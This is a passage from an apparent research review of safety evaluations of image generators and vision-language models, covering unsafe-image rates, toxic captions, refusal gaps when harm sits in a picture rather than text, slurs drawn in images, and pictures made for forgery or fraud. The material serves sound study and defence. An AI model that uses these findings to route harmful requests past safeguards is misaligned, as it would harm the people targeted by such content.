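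The two diffusion models that Leng and colleagues tested also often produce unsafe images when asked for them directly. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, gave them 1,000 explicit prompts for nudity and judged the images with two detectors. One detector flagged 24% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 32% of those from Turbo, and the other flagged 54% and 66%. Turbo was less safe than Large on these prompts, although it was safer on the long prompts of Leng and colleagues.

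These results suggest that much of the gap between diffusion models and unified models comes from prompts that the diffusion models cannot interpret. Some differences between individual models remain when prompts are clear, but it is doubtful that unified models are less safe as a group.

*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) uses the I2P prompts to test six models that generate images token by token, including VILA-U and two sizes of Janus-Pro. Averaged over the seven categories, between 30% and 34% of their images were inappropriate, compared with the 39% that Schramowski and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two studies did not count inappropriate images in exactly the same way, but the newer models do not look worse.

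### Size and speed

Friedrich and colleagues found that a larger generator did not have a higher unsafe rate, although it might be expected to if capability raises that rate. They tripled the generator's size from 1.2 billion to 3.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The unsafe rate went from 16.6% to 16.3% without flagged training images, and from 20.6% to 19.7% with 1.2% unsafe training images. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

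Janus-Pro gives a similar result. The version with 7 billion parameters had a lower rate than the one with 1 billion in six of the seven I2P categories. The rate for hate, for example, fell from 38% to 28%. Only the rate for illegal activity rose, from 25% to 32%.

Size therefore does not drive the trend, at least in this range. Capability could still explain it, because Friedrich and colleagues enlarged only the part of the model that draws. They kept the same training data and text encoder, so the larger model received the same encoding of each prompt. Models released since 2022 have gained better text encoders, better captions and more varied training pictures, any of which could help a model follow an unsafe prompt. Changing only how well the text encoder understands language, without any safety training, would test the capability explanation better than changing the model's size.

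Making a model faster can also make it produce more unsafe images. Turbo needs four steps to remove the noise from an image, compared with 28 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, because its developers trained it to imitate the slower model. Ziv and Sharif used a different method to make a four-step version of FLUX Dev, which normally takes 50 steps. The unsafe rate rose from 26% to 33% on one detector and from 61% to 71% on the other.

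Both fast models were slightly less capable than the originals, as measured by predicted human preference for harmless pictures, and clearly less safe. Greater capability therefore cannot be the only reason unsafe rates rise. Running a slow model with fewer steps had a smaller effect. When Ziv and Sharif cut FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 16, the unsafe rate rose from 26% to 28% on the first detector and hardly changed on the second. Most of the increase in the fast models therefore seems to come from the extra training that makes them fast.

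### Unified models on other tasks

Unified models can do more than generate images from prompts. Lee and colleagues tested 15 such models on seven tasks. They started with a description of an unsafe picture and wrote a version of the request for each image task, changing the form of the input but not the intended result. They did the same for unsafe texts. Three AI models judged each output, and the table shows the average share they considered unsafe.

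| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Average of the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing from a prompt | 26.4% | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| Editing a picture | 29.0% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| Merging two pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% | 27.6% |
| Editing over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% | 37.4% |
| Writing from text | 6.2% | 36.4% | 45.5% |
| Writing from a picture | 5.5% | 26.5% | 32.3% |
| Writing from a picture and text | 12.7% | 36.0% | 36.6% |

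The open models did worst on the simplest image task, but they had lower rates of unsafe images than the two commercial models when merging pictures. Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often failed to understand the more complex instructions and produced arbitrary pictures that happened to be safe. The damaged images pose the same problem, but these pictures may look fine and only fail to follow the instruction. Counting damaged images would miss them, so judges would also have to record whether each picture follows the instruction.

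Different models support different tasks, and only three of the open ones can merge pictures. But the drop appears within each of those three. UniWorld-V1, for instance, had a rate of 59.6% when generating images from a prompt and 28.5% when merging pictures.

Nearly all the models were less safe when producing images than when producing text. Lee and colleagues attribute this to safety training that has concentrated on text. That is plausible for GPT-5, where the gap is large, but the image and text tests used different unsafe targets and category lists, so part of the gap could come from the requests themselves.

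To test whether better models are less safe, Lee and colleagues also compared four models' unsafe rates for images with their scores on GenEval, which measures how accurately a model draws what a prompt describes. They report a correlation of 0.53, but with only four models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about half the time. They probably used the unsafe rates for drawing from a prompt, which give 0.53. The image rates printed beside the correlation are averages over several tasks and give about −0.28 instead.

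Their comparison of Show-o and its successor, Show-o2, is more informative. Show-o2 uses a stronger language model, Qwen2.5. The unsafe rate rose from 15.5% to 54.1% for text generation, but only from 60.6% to 65.8% for image generation from a prompt. The two versions differ in other ways too, so the language model may not be the only cause of these changes.

### Who appears in sexual images

Leng and colleagues tested which gender unified models depict when a sexual prompt doesn't specify one. They wrote ten prompts with neutral terms such as "a person" and had each model draw ten images per prompt. Two people recorded whether the figures looked female or male. TokenFlow could not produce explicit images, so the results cover the other four models.

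| Model | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| VILA-U | 62.7% | 37.3% |
| Janus | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| Janus Pro | 18.0% | 82.0% |

Three of the four models drew women more often than men, though Janus was close to even, and Janus Pro drew mostly men. The unweighted average is 54% female. The results show strong biases in individual models but no consistent bias across unified models. Janus Pro is an enlarged version of Janus with more training data, so even closely related models can lean in opposite directions. With only ten prompts, the wording of one or two could also have shifted the percentages considerably.

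## How models that describe images produce offensive text

An image-to-text model can write offensive text only if it has learned offensive words, either from captions or from the text that trained its language model. Something in the picture usually makes those words more likely. Safety training can stop the model from writing them, but it works less reliably when the harmful content is in the picture.

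### The 2023 caption test

Wang and colleagues tested eight image-to-text models, one of them in two versions, on 21,559 pornographic, bloody or violent pictures. The table shows the share of pictures for which the Perspective API rated at least one of a model's ten captions as toxic. The last column covers the "violent" pictures, which are photographs of protests.

| Model | All pictures | Pornographic | Bloody | Protests |
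|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| VinVL | 2.1% | 4.9% | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| OFA | 3.4% | 6.9% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| GIT | 11.6% | 26.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| GRIT | 12.8% | 20.8% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| LLaVA | 29.3% | 65.5% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| BLIP | 32.5% | 77.9% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| BLIP2, further trained on COCO | 37.6% | 89.4% | 9.4% | 2.6% |
| BLIP2 | 40.4% | 95.0% | 7.8% | 3.8% |

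The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of pictures. Pornography makes up 40% of the set but about 94% of the pictures for which BLIP2 wrote a toxic caption. If 10% of the pictures had been pornographic, BLIP2's overall rate would have been about 13%.

GRIT has the highest rate on protest photographs, probably for a different reason. Some of its captions were strings of unrelated words that included an offensive one. GRIT has a small text decoder and normally searches for the most probable caption, but Wang and colleagues made every model pick words at random from the more likely ones. Some of GRIT's offensive words may have come from chance rather than the picture. The method of choosing words also affected GIT's captions, which were most toxic with one of the random methods.

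### Accurate description or offensive language?

A high rate in this test does not necessarily mean that a model insults anyone, because an accurate caption of a pornographic picture can count as toxic. Wang and colleagues mark the word "naked" as toxic in their examples, yet it appears in several of the reference captions, which state what the pictures show. The test does not distinguish accurate captions like these from others that used vulgar slang where a neutral word would have done.

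This affects the ranking. CLIP-ViL learned captioning from collections of mostly everyday scenes, so it may have scored well partly because it misdescribed pornographic pictures. Diffusion models benefited similarly when judges labelled their damaged images as safe.

A text classifier can distinguish plain language from abuse, but without access to the picture it cannot check whether the person shown is really naked. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), a method for making CLIP safer, scores captions of explicit pictures for both explicit content and toxicity, using a GPT-based classifier and the Perspective API. This helps distinguish explicit subject matter from offensive wording, but a clean caption that misdescribes the picture would still pass. A judge would need to see the picture and the caption together, and record whether the caption is accurate and whether its language is more offensive than an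 accurate description requires. Accuracy matters because blind users and content moderators may need to know that a picture is pornographic.

Captions of harmless pictures largely avoid this ambiguity, since an ordinary portrait gives a model no reason to use sexual or violent words. *PaliGemma 2* (2024), which presents a family of Google models, reports Perspective API results for captions of face photographs, counting only scores above 0.8. In any gender, ethnic or age group, at most 0.39% of captions were flagged as toxic, 0.52% as insults and 0.83% as threats. Some of the threat flags may be false alarms, since a caption of a portrait is unlikely to contain a threat.

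### Captions learned from the web

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to training data. The three models with the lowest rates learned from small, clean collections such as COCO, while the others used much more web data, including CC12M and LAION-400M. Many also started from networks that others had trained on web data, such as CLIP or the language models OPT and LLaMA.

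CLIP-ViL complicates this account because it uses CLIP's image encoder but had the lowest rate. An image encoder trained on web data is therefore not enough to produce toxic captions. The text generator must also have learned toxic words. Further training on clean captions does not easily remove those words, as BLIP2's rate fell only from 40.4% to 37.6% after further training on COCO.

A ranking of models cannot isolate the effect of captions because the models differ in too many other ways. Wang and colleagues came closer by training models further with toxic pairs. After training in which 5% of the pairs combined a harmless picture with a toxic caption, the large version of GIT wrote toxic captions for 20.9% of test pictures, up from 12.6%. Toxic captions can therefore affect how a model describes other pictures, including kinds it did not see with those captions. Toxicity did not simply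 rise with the share of toxic captions, since this was the most toxic of five versions and two of the others had trained on a larger share.

More recent training sets still contain such captions. *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025) examined the image-caption pairs that teach LLaVA to connect pictures with language. A text classifier flagged 892 captions as toxic with more than 80% confidence. Two other models, including the image classifier LlavaGuard, flagged 7,111 images. Together, the checks flagged 7,531 distinct pairs, so 420 of the flagged captions belonged to images that neither of the other models had flagged. The study removed all 7,531 pairs, but these counts do not measure how much the captions affect LLaVA's answers.

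### Larger and newer models

Wang and colleagues also found that larger models were more toxic. The rate rose from 32.5% for the base version of BLIP to 34.6% for the large one, and from 11.6% to 12.6% for GIT. They suggest that larger models memorize more of the harmful material in their training data. A larger model may also describe a pornographic picture more accurately, which would raise its rate in this test without making it more insulting.

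Later tests do not show the same pattern. *REVAL* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) scored 26 models on the same three kinds of picture, from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer models. The score combines the Perspective API's rating of the answers with how often a model refuses. In four families (BLIP2 with OPT, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna and InstructBLIP with Flan-T5), the larger version scored 0.5 to 3.9 points higher. The three sizes of PaliGemma 2, from 3 billion to 28 billion parameters, performed about equally on face photographs.

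Scores varied much more between model families than between model sizes. BLIP2 with OPT scored 63 to 67, LLaVA-1.5 scored 81 to 83, GPT-4o scored 92, and Phi-3-Vision, a small open model from Microsoft, scored 94. Part of the gap arises because BLIP2 almost never declined to describe a toxic picture.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. For newer ones, the best evidence comes from tests with harmful requests. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the share of unsafe answers fell over three generations of Alibaba's open models, from 53.8% for Qwen2-VL to 46.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 31.3% for Qwen3-VL. Within Qwen2.5-VL, the rate also fell with size, from 54.8% with 3 billion parameters to 38.2% with 7 billion.

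Shi and colleagues' test covers malware, fraud and privacy as well as toxic content, so its figures can't be compared directly with BLIP2's 40.4%. Hate speech and sexual content had lower rates than most of the other categories. Shi and colleagues think safety training works better on these familiar moderation topics than on requests for complicated instructions.

### What the language model brings

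Comparing models with the same image encoder gives a rough idea of how much the language model matters. BLIP2 and InternLM-XComposer both use the EVA-CLIP encoder, but in the *REVAL* test the larger BLIP2 with OPT scored 67 and InternLM-XComposer scored 80. These two models also differ in how they were trained on images, so the language model may not explain the whole gap. MiniGPT-4 scored 79 with the smaller Vicuna and 83 with Llama 2.

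Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025), in *SGM*, looked for the source of harmful answers inside the models. They collected 2,163 toxic answers about pictures and wrote a safe counterpart to each. For every neuron $m$ in the layers that process picture and text together, they recorded its strongest activation on each example. They then calculated $a_m$, the probability that a random toxic example activates the neuron more strongly than a random safe one. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron does not distinguish between them. While the model writes an answer, a program multiplies the activation of every neuron with $a_m$ above 0.5 by

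$$\lambda_m = 2(1-a_m)$$

The method halves the activation of a neuron with an $a_m$ of 0.75 and zeroes the activation of one that separates the examples perfectly. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an operator can switch it on or off.

On LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, the average harmful rate fell from 45.0% to 4.5%. Refusals stayed below 1%, so they don't explain the drop. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with pictures, fell from 25.1 to 23.4.

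"Harmful" covers 13 categories here, including legal, financial and health advice. With ordinary pictures, harmful answers also fell in the two categories closest to toxic content, from 40% to 4% for hate speech and from 64% to 8% for sexual content. Each of these categories seems to have had 25 test cases, so 4% is a single answer.

The method damps every neuron that responds even slightly more to toxic examples, and Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen report that this is a large share of the neurons. The experiment therefore does not show that a few "toxic neurons" cause the problem. Toxic output may instead depend on a broad pattern of activity. Damping an equally large random set of neurons would help show how specific the effect is.

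A second comparison points more directly to the language model. Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen chose the neurons again using only text, then applied the result to LLaVA's answers about pictures. The harmful rate was 6%, the same as with neurons chosen from pictures and text. Much of what produces harmful answers about pictures seems to overlap with what produces harmful text in general. But with the text-based version, the median answer was 23 tokens instead of 88, and 161 of the 313 answers had fewer than 50 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from the model writing too little to cause harm.

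### What the image features contribute

The vectors from the image encoder contain information about whether a picture is toxic. *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs* (2025) detects toxic scenes using the summary vector that CLIP already computes inside two LLaVA models, without training a separate detector. This does not prove that the information leads to offensive words. To test that, researchers have to remove the information and see what the model then writes.

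Wang and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a small extra layer between the image encoder and the text decoder. The layer $f_\theta$ turns the encoded picture $\tau(x)$ into a new version, $z=f_\theta(\tau(x))$. Training aims to find

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\;\left[\mathrm{SMI}(y,z)-\beta\,\mathrm{SMI}(a,z)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the correct caption and $a$ is a binary toxicity label. Squared-loss mutual information (SMI) measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other and is zero if they are independent. The layer should therefore keep information that helps predict the caption and discard information that reveals toxicity. The weight $\beta$, set to 0.01, balances these two aims.

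Training alternates between two steps. First, a small classifier learns to predict toxicity from $z$. Then the layer is trained to make the classifier do worse while keeping the correct captions probable. The rest of the model does not change. Wang and colleagues used 5,000 harmless pairs from COCO and 5,000 toxic pairs.

| Model | Pictures with a toxic caption | Match with reference captions (ROUGE) | Match with the picture (CLIPScore) |
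|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, large | 34.6% → 5.2% | 42.0 → 25.4 | 28.2 → 17.5 |
| GIT, large | 12.6% → 2.9% | 35.0 → 28.0 | 27.5 → 18.7 |
| GRIT | 12.8% → 9.4% | 24.5 → 39.1 | 21.2 → 22.1 |

Banning a list of offensive words was much less effective, lowering BLIP's rate only to 26.7%. The layer worked better without changing the decoder or its vocabulary, which supports the idea that image features trigger toxic captions.

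However, the layer may have removed much more than toxicity. In the two models where toxic captions fell most, CLIPScore, which measures how well a caption matches its picture, fell by about a third. In GRIT, CLIPScore did not fall, and toxicity decreased far less. For a picture of a naked woman in bed with a man, BLIP with the layer wrote that a man was standing next to another man. A layer that blurred the picture might also have prevented many toxic captions. Comparing the two layers at the same CLIPScore would show how much of the effect is specific to toxicity.

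Wang and colleagues blame part of the quality loss on measures that count matching words, because removing an offensive word also removes a match. CLIPScore does not count matching words, so this explanation does not apply to it. Two annotators compared 50 pairs of captions and rated the original and altered BLIP about equally on quality, which suggests that the annotators paid more attention to how the captions read than to whether they were true. The toxic training pairs came from the same collection as the test pictures, so the layer may have trained on some of the test pictures.

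### Safety training after vision is added

The language model in an image-to-text model has often learned to refuse harmful requests before developers add the image encoder. Further training on images can weaken those refusals. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which even harmless training data had this effect. It also notes that safety training based mainly on text leaves gaps in how safely the model handles images.

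*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in ten recent models. For 472 harmful aims, the study combined different requests with different pictures to vary one while keeping the other fixed. The table shows how often each model refused a harmful request without a picture, the same request with a harmful picture, and a neutral request about the activity in a harmful picture.

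| Model | Harmful request, no picture | Harmful request and picture | Neutral request, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 96.8% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 97.5% | 50.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 57.8% |
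| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.4% | 55.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 10.4% |

Adding a picture to harmful text no longer makes most models much less likely to refuse it. Refusal rates fell by more than ten points only for Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V, and two models became clearly stricter. When the harm was only in the picture, every model refused less often, but the size of the drop varied widely. It was 6 points for Qwen3.5 and 48 for its "thinking" version, which reasons before answering.

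These figures probably exaggerate how safe the models are with text, because Li, Zhang and colleagues chose aims that models usually refuse when they are stated in text. A model can also fail to refuse without giving a toxic answer. It can describe a harmful picture harmlessly or misunderstand what the picture shows.

The study also found that refusals of pictures rely partly on what models learned from text. When Li, Zhang and colleagues disabled the small set of neurons most involved in refusing harmful text, refusals of harmful written requests fell by 43 points on average, and refusals of harmful pictures paired with a neutral request fell by 20 points. They also searched for neurons tied to harmful pictures but found at most nine per model, and disabling them had no consistent effect. They infer that models spread their response to harmful pictures over many neurons. They recommend safety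 training that works directly on how models represent pictures, because training on text may not carry over.

### A harmless picture and a harmless sentence

Text can be demeaning even if nothing in it is offensive. *MDIT-Bench* (Jin, Qi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of toxicity. Explicit toxicity uses openly insulting language. Single-implicit toxicity avoids such language, but a reader can recognise it from the text or the picture alone. Dual-implicit toxicity appears only when the text and picture are combined. For example, a question about whether the people in a picture are better suited to picking cotton becomes racist when the picture shows Black people.

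Jin and colleagues built their test from prejudiced questions, replacing the name of the group in each with a reference to a picture. They matched the questions with 29,097 pictures from the internet, which gave 112,873 multiple-choice questions. Each has one acceptable answer, two prejudiced ones and two distractors, so guessing would score 20%.

Qwen2-VL did best, with 67% for its 7-billion-parameter version, followed by BLIP2 with 41%. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24% or 35%, depending on size, and CogVLM2 scored 18%, slightly worse than guessing. CogVLM2 could handle the format, since it scored 83% on easier questions without dual-implicit toxicity. The wrong answers were mostly the prejudiced ones. BLIP2 beat LLaVA-1.5 on this test but did worse on the *REVAL* test, so a model that uses more polite language is not necessarily more sensitive to prejudice.

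The scores measure which answers models choose, not how often they write something demeaning on their own. One of the prejudiced options combines the acceptable answer with the prejudiced one, and Qwen2-VL and CogVLM2 often chose it, perhaps because they tend to pick longer answers. The test also defines prejudice broadly. About 43% of the questions fall under "subcultural discrimination" or "negative cognition", which cover subjects such as cosplay, divination and bad habits, while only 3% concern racism.

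A model might fail such questions because it does not recognise the person in the picture, or because it does not connect that person with the sentence. Research on physical danger suggests the second failure is common. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, made 60 pairs of pictures that differ in one small region, such as a laundry detergent pod on a child's saucer. Each picture and each request is harmless alone, but one combination in every pair is dangerous. Three models judged whether the combinations were safe and answered a separate question about what the picture showed.

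The models judged a dangerous combination safe 78 times, although in 61 of those cases they had identified the object that made it dangerous. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced the failure by copying the models' internal activity for one picture of a pair into their processing of the other. Information about the hazard normally passes from the picture to the text that follows it and then to the last position before the answer. In the missed cases, it faded between the picture and the text. Strengthening that connection enabled the models to detect 32 of 59 hazards they had missed.

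The same fault could explain why models miss demeaning combinations, but the experiment did not include any. Jin and colleagues' test would show whether this is the reason if it included a question about who is in the picture.

### Text, images and languages

Shi and colleagues compared harmful text with harmful pictures in ten languages, using 100,440 pairs of pictures and requests. In about half of the pairs, the request is harmful and the picture is harmless. In the rest, most of the harm is in the picture. GPT-5 judged the models' answers and agreed with human reviewers about 93% of the time.

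On average, models gave unsafe answers to 47.2% of the pairs with harmful text and 32.3% of those with harmful pictures. With pictures that contained no written words, the rate was 21.2%. In the study by Li, Zhang and colleagues, however, models refused harmful text much more reliably than harmful pictures. Both findings may be right, because a model that doesn't refuse gives an unsafe answer only if it also understands the harmful meaning and acts on it. A written request states that meaning openly, whereas a model may answer a mild question about a harmful picture without saying anything unsafe. The two studies also chose their requests differently.

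The gap varied widely between models. Qwen2-VL gave unsafe answers to 69.8% of the pairs with harmful text and 37.4% of those with harmful pictures. For Llama-3.2-V, both rates were about 23%.

The unsafe rate varied less between languages, ranging from 37.5% in English to 44.0% in Finnish when averaged over 11 models. Norwegian also had a low rate, but Shi and colleagues suspect that the models followed Norwegian instructions poorly. They treat English and Chinese as languages with plentiful training data and group the other eight together, although French, German and Spanish are common on the web. The table compares the two groups across three generations of Qwen.

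| Model | Harmful text: English and Chinese | Harmful text: other languages | Harmful picture: English and Chinese | Harmful picture: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 67.8% | 70.3% | 43.6% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 49.7% | 56.6% | 37.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 23.8% | 35.7% | 26.4% | 29.8% |

Each generation of models was safer than the last with harmful text, but safety improved most in English and Chinese. The gap between these two languages and the others grew from 2.5 points to about 12, probably because developers have more safety training data in English and Chinese.

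With harmful pictures, the older Qwen2-VL was less safe in English and Chinese than in the other eight languages, and the average over all models shows the same pattern. Shi and colleagues attribute this to models understanding English and Chinese better. A model that misreads a picture or a request in Arabic may give a harmless answer by mistake. They expect this protection to disappear as models improve in other languages. Qwen3-VL fits that prediction, since it was less safe in the other eight languages with both kinds of input.

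## Offensive words and messages drawn inside images

Image generators can also draw offensive text as part of a picture. A slur on a T-shirt or a shop sign makes an otherwise harmless picture toxic, and a judge that checks only for nudity, violence and blood will usually miss it.

### How image models learned to write

Early diffusion models drew shapes that looked like letters but rarely formed words. Newer ones, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, spell better because they combine several text encoders, often including a large language model. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that leading models get 83% to 87% of words right on CVTG-2K, a test whose prompts each ask for two to five separate pieces of text. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports 87.5% overall for a newer model, with 89.2% on prompts for two pieces of text and 85.7% on prompts for five.

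Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) found in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* that a very small part of a model determines which words it draws. They ran a model on a prompt for a sign with one word and saved what each attention layer, where information from the prompt enters the image, computed from the prompt. Then they generated a sign with a different word, but replaced one layer's values with the saved ones. If the first word appeared on the new sign, that layer controlled the text. They found one such layer out of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3, one out of 22 in DeepFloyd IF and three out of 70 in SDXL, in each case containing less than 1% of the model's parameters.

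### ToxicBench

*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToxicBench to measure how readily image generators draw offensive words. It has 218 prompt templates, such as one for a panda holding a sign, each with a gap for a word. The word list comes from an earlier version of the paper, for which Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) collected 2,954 English slurs. They kept the 437 that Detoxify, an open-source text classifier, scored above 0.9 for toxicity. They reserved 100 of these words for testing, which gives 21,800 test prompts, and used the rest to train safer models.

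EasyOCR, an optical character recognition (OCR) program, reads any text in an image, and Detoxify rates that text for toxicity. The table shows the share of images flagged by this method and by two image classifiers, Stable Diffusion's own safety filter and the Multi-Headed Detector, which detects unsafe scenes. The figures for Infinity, an autoregressive model, come from the 2025 version.

| Model | OCR and Detoxify | Stable Diffusion filter | Multi-Headed Detector |
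|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 90.8% | 46.5% | 16.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 76.4% | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| Infinity | 64.8% | 31.2% | 9.7% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 60.6% | 34.3% | 6.4% |
| SDXL | 49.7% | 27.5% | 6.6% |

Kumar and colleagues assume that every image the OCR method did not flag contains toxic text that it missed. Some of these images do, because Detoxify gave very low scores to misspelt slurs that a person would still recognise. Others may contain no readable slur, since participants in a user study judged only 78.7% of the images from toxic prompts to be unsafe. SDXL's low rate may therefore reflect poor spelling more than safety, just as damaged pictures lowered the unsafe rates of some diffusion models.

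The choice of words also makes the OCR method look more reliable than it is. Detoxify both selected the words and judged the output, so it flags every correctly spelled word on the list. The selection removed 85% of the original slurs and favoured words that are offensive in any context. Whether other expressions are offensive depends on the picture. The 2025 version gives the example of "yellow fever", which names a disease on a hospital notice but can refer to a sexual preference beside a picture of certain people.

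Every ToxicBench prompt names the offensive word to draw, so the test measures how readily models draw such words when asked, not how often they do so unprompted. Models do add text that nobody requested. In *WeGenBench* (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 drew about 82% of the requested characters, but only 43% of the characters it drew had been requested. Researchers could measure how often models draw offensive words unprompted by running OCR and a text classifier on images generated from harmless prompts.

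*From Perception to Punchline* (2025) presents a meme generator and reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 3.3% of its memes as high-risk. This is only a rough indication of how often the generated memes are offensive, because the rating also covers political sensitivity and the user-supplied tags for one of the high-risk memes included "hate".

### Why methods against nudity do not work on words

Image classifiers trained on unsafe scenes recognise visual features such as bare skin but not the meaning of written words, as Koltermann (2026) explains in *Memes Without Hate Speech*, an article from CISPA, the German research centre where Kumar works. Stable Diffusion's filter did better than the Multi-Headed Detector, and Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the filter's use of CLIP. Removing images of written slurs from the training data would probably not help much either, since a model can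 presumably spell them with letters it learned from harmless signs.

Methods that change the model itself tend to damage harmless words as well. Kumar and colleagues measure the damage with the Levenshtein distance (LD), the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Models often draw extra text, such as a whole newspaper page, which would inflate this number. The researchers therefore compare the requested word $w$ with every short run of text $g$ in the OCR output $o$ and keep the smallest distance:

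$$\mathrm{NGramLD}(w,o)=\min_{g\in G(o)}\mathrm{LD}(w,g)$$

Here $G(o)$ is the set of all these short runs. A good safety method should raise the score a lot for offensive words and hardly at all for harmless ones.

| Method | Model | Increase for harmless words | Increase for offensive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| ESD | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Training the text-drawing layers | Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
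| Training the text-drawing layers | DeepFloyd IF | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Training the text-drawing layers | SDXL | 4.8 | 5.7 |

AURA dampens neurons that respond to toxic text, much like the method that reduced harmful answers from LLaVA. On this measure, AURA damaged harmless words almost as much as offensive ones, though it looks more selective on the ordinary Levenshtein distance (5.4 against 9.0). ESD, which trains a model to avoid a chosen concept, does not work with Stable Diffusion 3, and its result for version 1.4 means little because that model can barely render text in images.

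The table leaves out SafeCLIP because its published changes were wrongly calculated as the sum of the scores before and after, not the difference. The ordinary Levenshtein distance rose by 6.6 for harmless words and 7.9 for offensive ones, so SafeCLIP seems to have damaged text in general.

The last three rows show Kumar and colleagues' own method, which builds on the work of Staniszewski and colleagues. They generated pairs of almost identical pictures, one with an offensive word and the other with a harmless replacement. They then trained only the text-drawing layers to produce the harmless picture from the offensive prompt. When they trained all the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 3 instead, the score for offensive words rose by only 0.5.

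This method replaced one from the 2025 version, which retrained the CLIP text encoder. The older method lowered the score for correct characters more on harmless words (from 90 to 60) than on offensive ones (from 93 to 69).

The new method also makes harmless text considerably harder to read. After the training, participants in the user study judged 26.6% of the images from toxic prompts to be unsafe, down from 78.7%, but the share of harmless text they could read fell from 83.4% to 55.4%. Kumar and colleagues describe harmless text as preserved, but a loss of this size would probably matter for uses such as poster design.

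### FVH-Bench and pictures made for a harmful purpose

A picture can also carry a harmful message without any offensive words. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "functional visual harm" for the risk from what a picture enables rather than what it shows. One example is a child-friendly cartoon poster with dangerous advice about medication.

Their test, from October 2026, has 669 image prompts covering five purposes: helping someone carry out a harmful act, fabricating evidence, imitating an app or a conversation, borrowing an institution's authority, and making a harmful message persuasive. Only some of its ten subject areas, such as hate and sexual exploitation, concern toxic content. Others include fraud, forged documents and medical misinformation.

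The test has three main measures:

- Refusal is the share of all prompts that a model declines for safety reasons.
- Harm realisation runs from 1 to 5. A picture scores 1 if the requested harm is absent or has become a warning, and 5 if nearly all the harmful content is clearly visible.
- Usability also runs from 1 to 5 and rates how well the finished picture would serve its harmful purpose. A forged certificate marked as a training example can score high on realisation, if the prompt asked for that mark, but low on usability.

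Three AI models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3) scored the pictures, and Zhu and colleagues averaged their scores. On 300 pictures, the averages agreed closely with human ratings (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94). The three models also rated how faithfully each picture followed its prompt.

| Model | Refusal | Harm realisation | Usability | Faithfulness to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
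| GPT Image 2 | 5.4% | 4.93 | 4.20 | 4.64 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 3.6% | 4.91 | 4.14 | 4.55 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.5% | 4.84 | 4.06 | 4.62 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.1% | 4.76 | 4.18 | 4.57 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 2.8% | 4.67 | 3.91 | 4.39 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.0% | 4.59 | 3.84 | 4.33 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1.9% | 4.56 | 3.87 | 4.06 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.5% | 4.37 | 3.73 | 4.09 |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 2.7% | 3.93 | 3.67 | 4.01 |
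| Wan 2.7 Image Pro | 0.9% | 3.83 | 3.53 | 3.79 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.5% | 3.68 | 3.46 | 3.73 |

The picture scores exclude refused prompts, so a model that refused 99 prompts out of 100 and drew the last one perfectly would score 5 for harm realisation. Refusals here are too rare to matter much. GPT Image 2 refused most often, yet its pictures were also the most harmful. Zhu and colleagues report that 94.6% of them scored above 4 for harm realisation. GPT Image 2 also did not refuse exactly 94.6% of the prompts, so the reported figure may be a share of all 669 prompts rather than of the pictures. If so, every picture it produced scored above 4.

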